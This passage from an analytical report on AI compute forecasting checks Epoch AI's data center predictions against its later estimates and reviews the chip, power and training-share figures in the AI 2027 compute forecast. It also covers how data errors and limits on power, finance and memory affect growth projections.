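| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Not by November 30 | 811 MW | at least 6 months |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 1 | 1,154 MW | 3 to 4 months |

All five were late, by a median of about four months. Prometheus and the Fayetteville site, which Epoch AI now calls Fairwater Atlanta, would still be under a gigawatt at a ratio of 1.4, based on the IT power in Epoch AI's list for the end of November.

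These results compare Epoch AI's forecasts with its own later estimates, which can also be wrong. Fairwater Atlanta would pass a gigawatt if its IT power were 31% higher than estimated, and Prometheus would if its IT power were 23% higher. Epoch AI expects four-fifths of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and both of these errors would be within that range.

The delays also have different causes. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed five data centers and a tent building from its Prometheus estimate on the advice of an industry expert who knew the project. Some of the shortfall there is a correction to what Epoch AI counts and isn't evidence of how fast Meta builds. At Abilene, Epoch AI had assumed that more buildings were running than Oracle's April post implied. It also moved the expected date for the last two buildings from July to November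 after reviewing the buildings' progress.

Epoch AI's other predictions from November 2025 did better. It expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and Epoch AI listed 1.475 million at the end of November. It expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in March, and its later data put the opening in mid-April. The date for Hyperion's first phase, January 2028, hasn't changed. (Heffernan's figure of 1,632 live megawatts for Hyperion, which section 7 questioned, is Epoch AI's projection for 2028.)

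Forecasts a few months ahead have also slipped. In the data behind its June 2026 analysis, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach 820,000 H100e ten days after the analysis, but in its September data it expected the matching increase in power on October 19. Prometheus was forecast to have a million H100e by October and had 770,000 at the end of November. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was forecast to have 990,000 by mid-November, but two weeks later it was not among the five largest sites, the smallest of which had 769,000. Colossus 2 was the exception, two weeks ahead of its June forecast.

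### Plans further ahead

The Epoch AI database includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Announcements in general are much less reliable. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the data center advisory company Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed sites over 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned power. It concludes that 25% of the planned power will be in use. Given its assumptions, that is probably too low, because built sites that fall short of their planned power would still use some.

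Plans can change after construction starts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI withdrew from an expansion at Abilene and that Microsoft took on the adjacent 900-megawatt site with Crusoe. A forecast of total capacity could still be right after that change, but a forecast of OpenAI's capacity would be wrong.

Forecasts in H100e also depend on chips that nobody has installed yet. Epoch AI projected 2 gigawatts of facility power and 4.2 million H100e by the end of 2028 for the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, which had no capacity in operation at the time. That is 2,100 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 880 at Abilene. If the site opened on time with Abilene's chips, it would have less than half the projected computing capacity.

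### The compute forecast in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its compute figures come from a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027.

Dean built this forecast from the supply of parts. He assumed that chips would do 1.35 times more computing per unit of silicon area each year, in line with past trends. For the area of silicon in finished AI chips, he expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to be the limits. He thought manufacturers could double their raw capacity for both each year, but that more difficult designs would reduce the useful growth to about 1.65 times:

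1.35 × 1.65 = about 2.25 times a year

Dean projected 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million had been sold and 16 million were operating (section 5), so his figure was within about 12% of both. He expects 40 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's sales trend implies about 45 million sold by then, with roughly 36 million running if chips start operating one quarter after sale. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total sold would pass 100 million around the end of 2027, as he predicted.

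His forecasts for individual companies were less accurate. The table adds the gains he expected in 2025 to his estimates for the end of 2024.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 million H100e | 5.0 million H100e |
| Meta | 2.7 million H100e | 2.3 million H100e |
| xAI | 1.5 million H100e | 0.55 million H100e |

The xAI forecast was nearly three times too high. Dean based it on the company's announcement that it would spend around $30 billion on AI servers in 2025. Because xAI owned a small share of the world's chips, the error hardly affected the total.

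Dean also underestimated how much power AI data centers would need. He expected 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but the estimates in section 1 are about 24 and 30 gigawatts. He assumed that each H100 accounts for 1,000 watts of a data center's peak power, while Epoch AI's figure is 1,740 to 2,030 watts. A forecast with the right number of H100e can therefore still greatly overstate how easily the electricity grid can supply them.

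To get from the world's chips to a training run, Dean multiplies the total by the leading company's share and by the fraction it uses for training. For the scenario's model "Agent-1", in training from July 2025 to February 2026, the calculation is:

18 million H100e × 9% × 40% = 648,000 H100e

At 30% utilization and 16-bit precision, eight months of training would total about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The 9% share was a good forecast, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 11% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. But the training run would be eight times as large as Grok 4's, the largest known.

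The 40% share for training is the most doubtful number. If final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, as they did in 2024, they used about 5% of its total compute (section 8). Replacing 40% with 5% reduces the estimated run to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as Grok 4. This doesn't prove Dean wrong, because a developer may have trained a larger model without disclosing it. But a much better chip count would not have corrected the error in the training share.

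Later steps depend even less on hardware data. Dean forecasts that the leading company will have about 15 million H100e at the end of 2027 and assigns 6% of that to AI systems doing research. He estimates that this could run 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens a second, and assumes that AI research would then go 2,000 times faster. Doubling the compute would roughly double the number of copies, but the 2,000 comes from the scenario's assumptions about what superintelligent researchers could achieve, which can't be tested by counting chips. Dean calls his production and ownership figures an informed forecast, and his breakdown of how developers use their compute a best guess.

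### How data errors affect a forecast

A constant gap in coverage cancels out of a growth rate (section 3). If coverage changes, the measured growth is:

measured growth = true growth × (later coverage ÷ earlier coverage)

Epoch AI's data center database is an extreme case of expanding coverage exaggerating growth. It covered about 15% of world capacity in November 2025 and 46% in December 2026. If world capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have grown 2.7-fold in those 13 months, while the total for the listed sites would have grown more than eightfold. Using the current list for both dates is better, because Epoch AI also estimates when each newly added site opened. However, the list still omits many older sites.

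Missing a single large site can also distort how fast the record for the largest cluster appears to grow. Pilz and colleagues list a Meta cluster with 24,576 GPUs as the leader in June 2024, so by their table the record grew eightfold in the nine months before Colossus 1 reached 200,000. Epoch AI has since estimated that Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000 H100e by August 2024. From that starting point, the record would have grown only 2.5-fold in about half a year.

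Such errors distort growth estimates less over a long period. If the known share of the largest clusters halved over six years, a true growth rate of 2.85 times a year would appear as 2.54. If it halved in one year, the measured growth for that year would be half the true figure.

An error in the level of an estimate shifts the date at which a forecast reaches a given capacity:

error in years = ln(error factor) ÷ ln(growth per year)

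| Growth per year | Estimate wrong by a factor of 1.4 | Estimate wrong by a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 9 months | 18 months |
| 2.5× | 4 months | 9 months |
| 3.3× | 3 months | 7 months |

When growth is fast, bad data therefore has fairly little effect on forecasts of dates, but small delays cause large errors in forecasts of capacity. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a forecast that has every site opening four months too early overstates capacity by about 36%.

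An error in the growth rate has a larger effect on longer forecasts. Growing from 200,000 to 20 million H100e takes five years at 2.5 times a year and less than four at 3.3 times, a difference of 14 months.

### Whether growth must slow

Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main limit. They projected that one cluster would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, the output of nine nuclear reactors, and they knew of no industrial site that used several gigawatts. They also expected difficulties with permits, equipment and local opposition. Lordstown, Ohio, where one of the Stargate sites is under construction, has since banned future data centers, according to Epoch AI.

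Developers can avoid waiting for the grid by generating their own power, as SpaceXAI does at Colossus 2 and as the developer of the Shackelford site plans to do with natural gas. They can also spread a training run over several campuses, which reduces the power needed at each site but not the total. Google reportedly did this for Gemini 1.0, but Epoch AI considers such networks uncommon and says developers have demonstrated them only below frontier scale.

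Money is another possible limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash their businesses bring in (operating cash flow). The companies would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep increasing that spending. In an August study of Anthropic, however, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

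Both can be true, because profitable companies can borrow for years, but spending can't outgrow the economy forever. If the computing capacity sold grows 2.5-fold each year and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much capacity as the year before, as Dean assumes, spending has to grow about 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI puts American investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026. At that growth rate, it would reach about 4.5% after two years and 8% after three, ignoring GDP growth. Spending could keep growing that long only if AI revenue rose very quickly.

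The four chip designers in section 5 already used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, so they can't grow much by outbidding other customers for it. To expand further, they need new factories or designs that use less memory per operation. Dean noted that the memory maker SK Hynix expected demand to grow only 1.6-fold a year, but he assumed producers would beat such forecasts. Growth in chip sales has so far kept up with his assumption.

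Dean expects the supply of silicon wafers to start limiting chip production after 2027, slowing its growth from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. At the rate of chip design improvement he uses, the computing capacity produced would then grow about 1.7-fold a year, doubling every 16 months. The slowdown may come later than he expects. AI chips used about 12% of advanced silicon in 2025. If their use grew 1.65-fold a year and the total supply grew 15% a year, they would need about a quarter of the supply in 2027 and half in 2029. The limit would then depend on how much phone and computer makers were willing to pay to keep their share.

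Longer training runs can make up for slower hardware growth only briefly. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the largest runs kept lengthening at the recent rate, they would last 16 months by 2030, past the point, at about nine months, where extending a run stops being worthwhile. Once runs stop getting longer, clusters would have to grow faster than before to keep training compute rising four- to fivefold a year.
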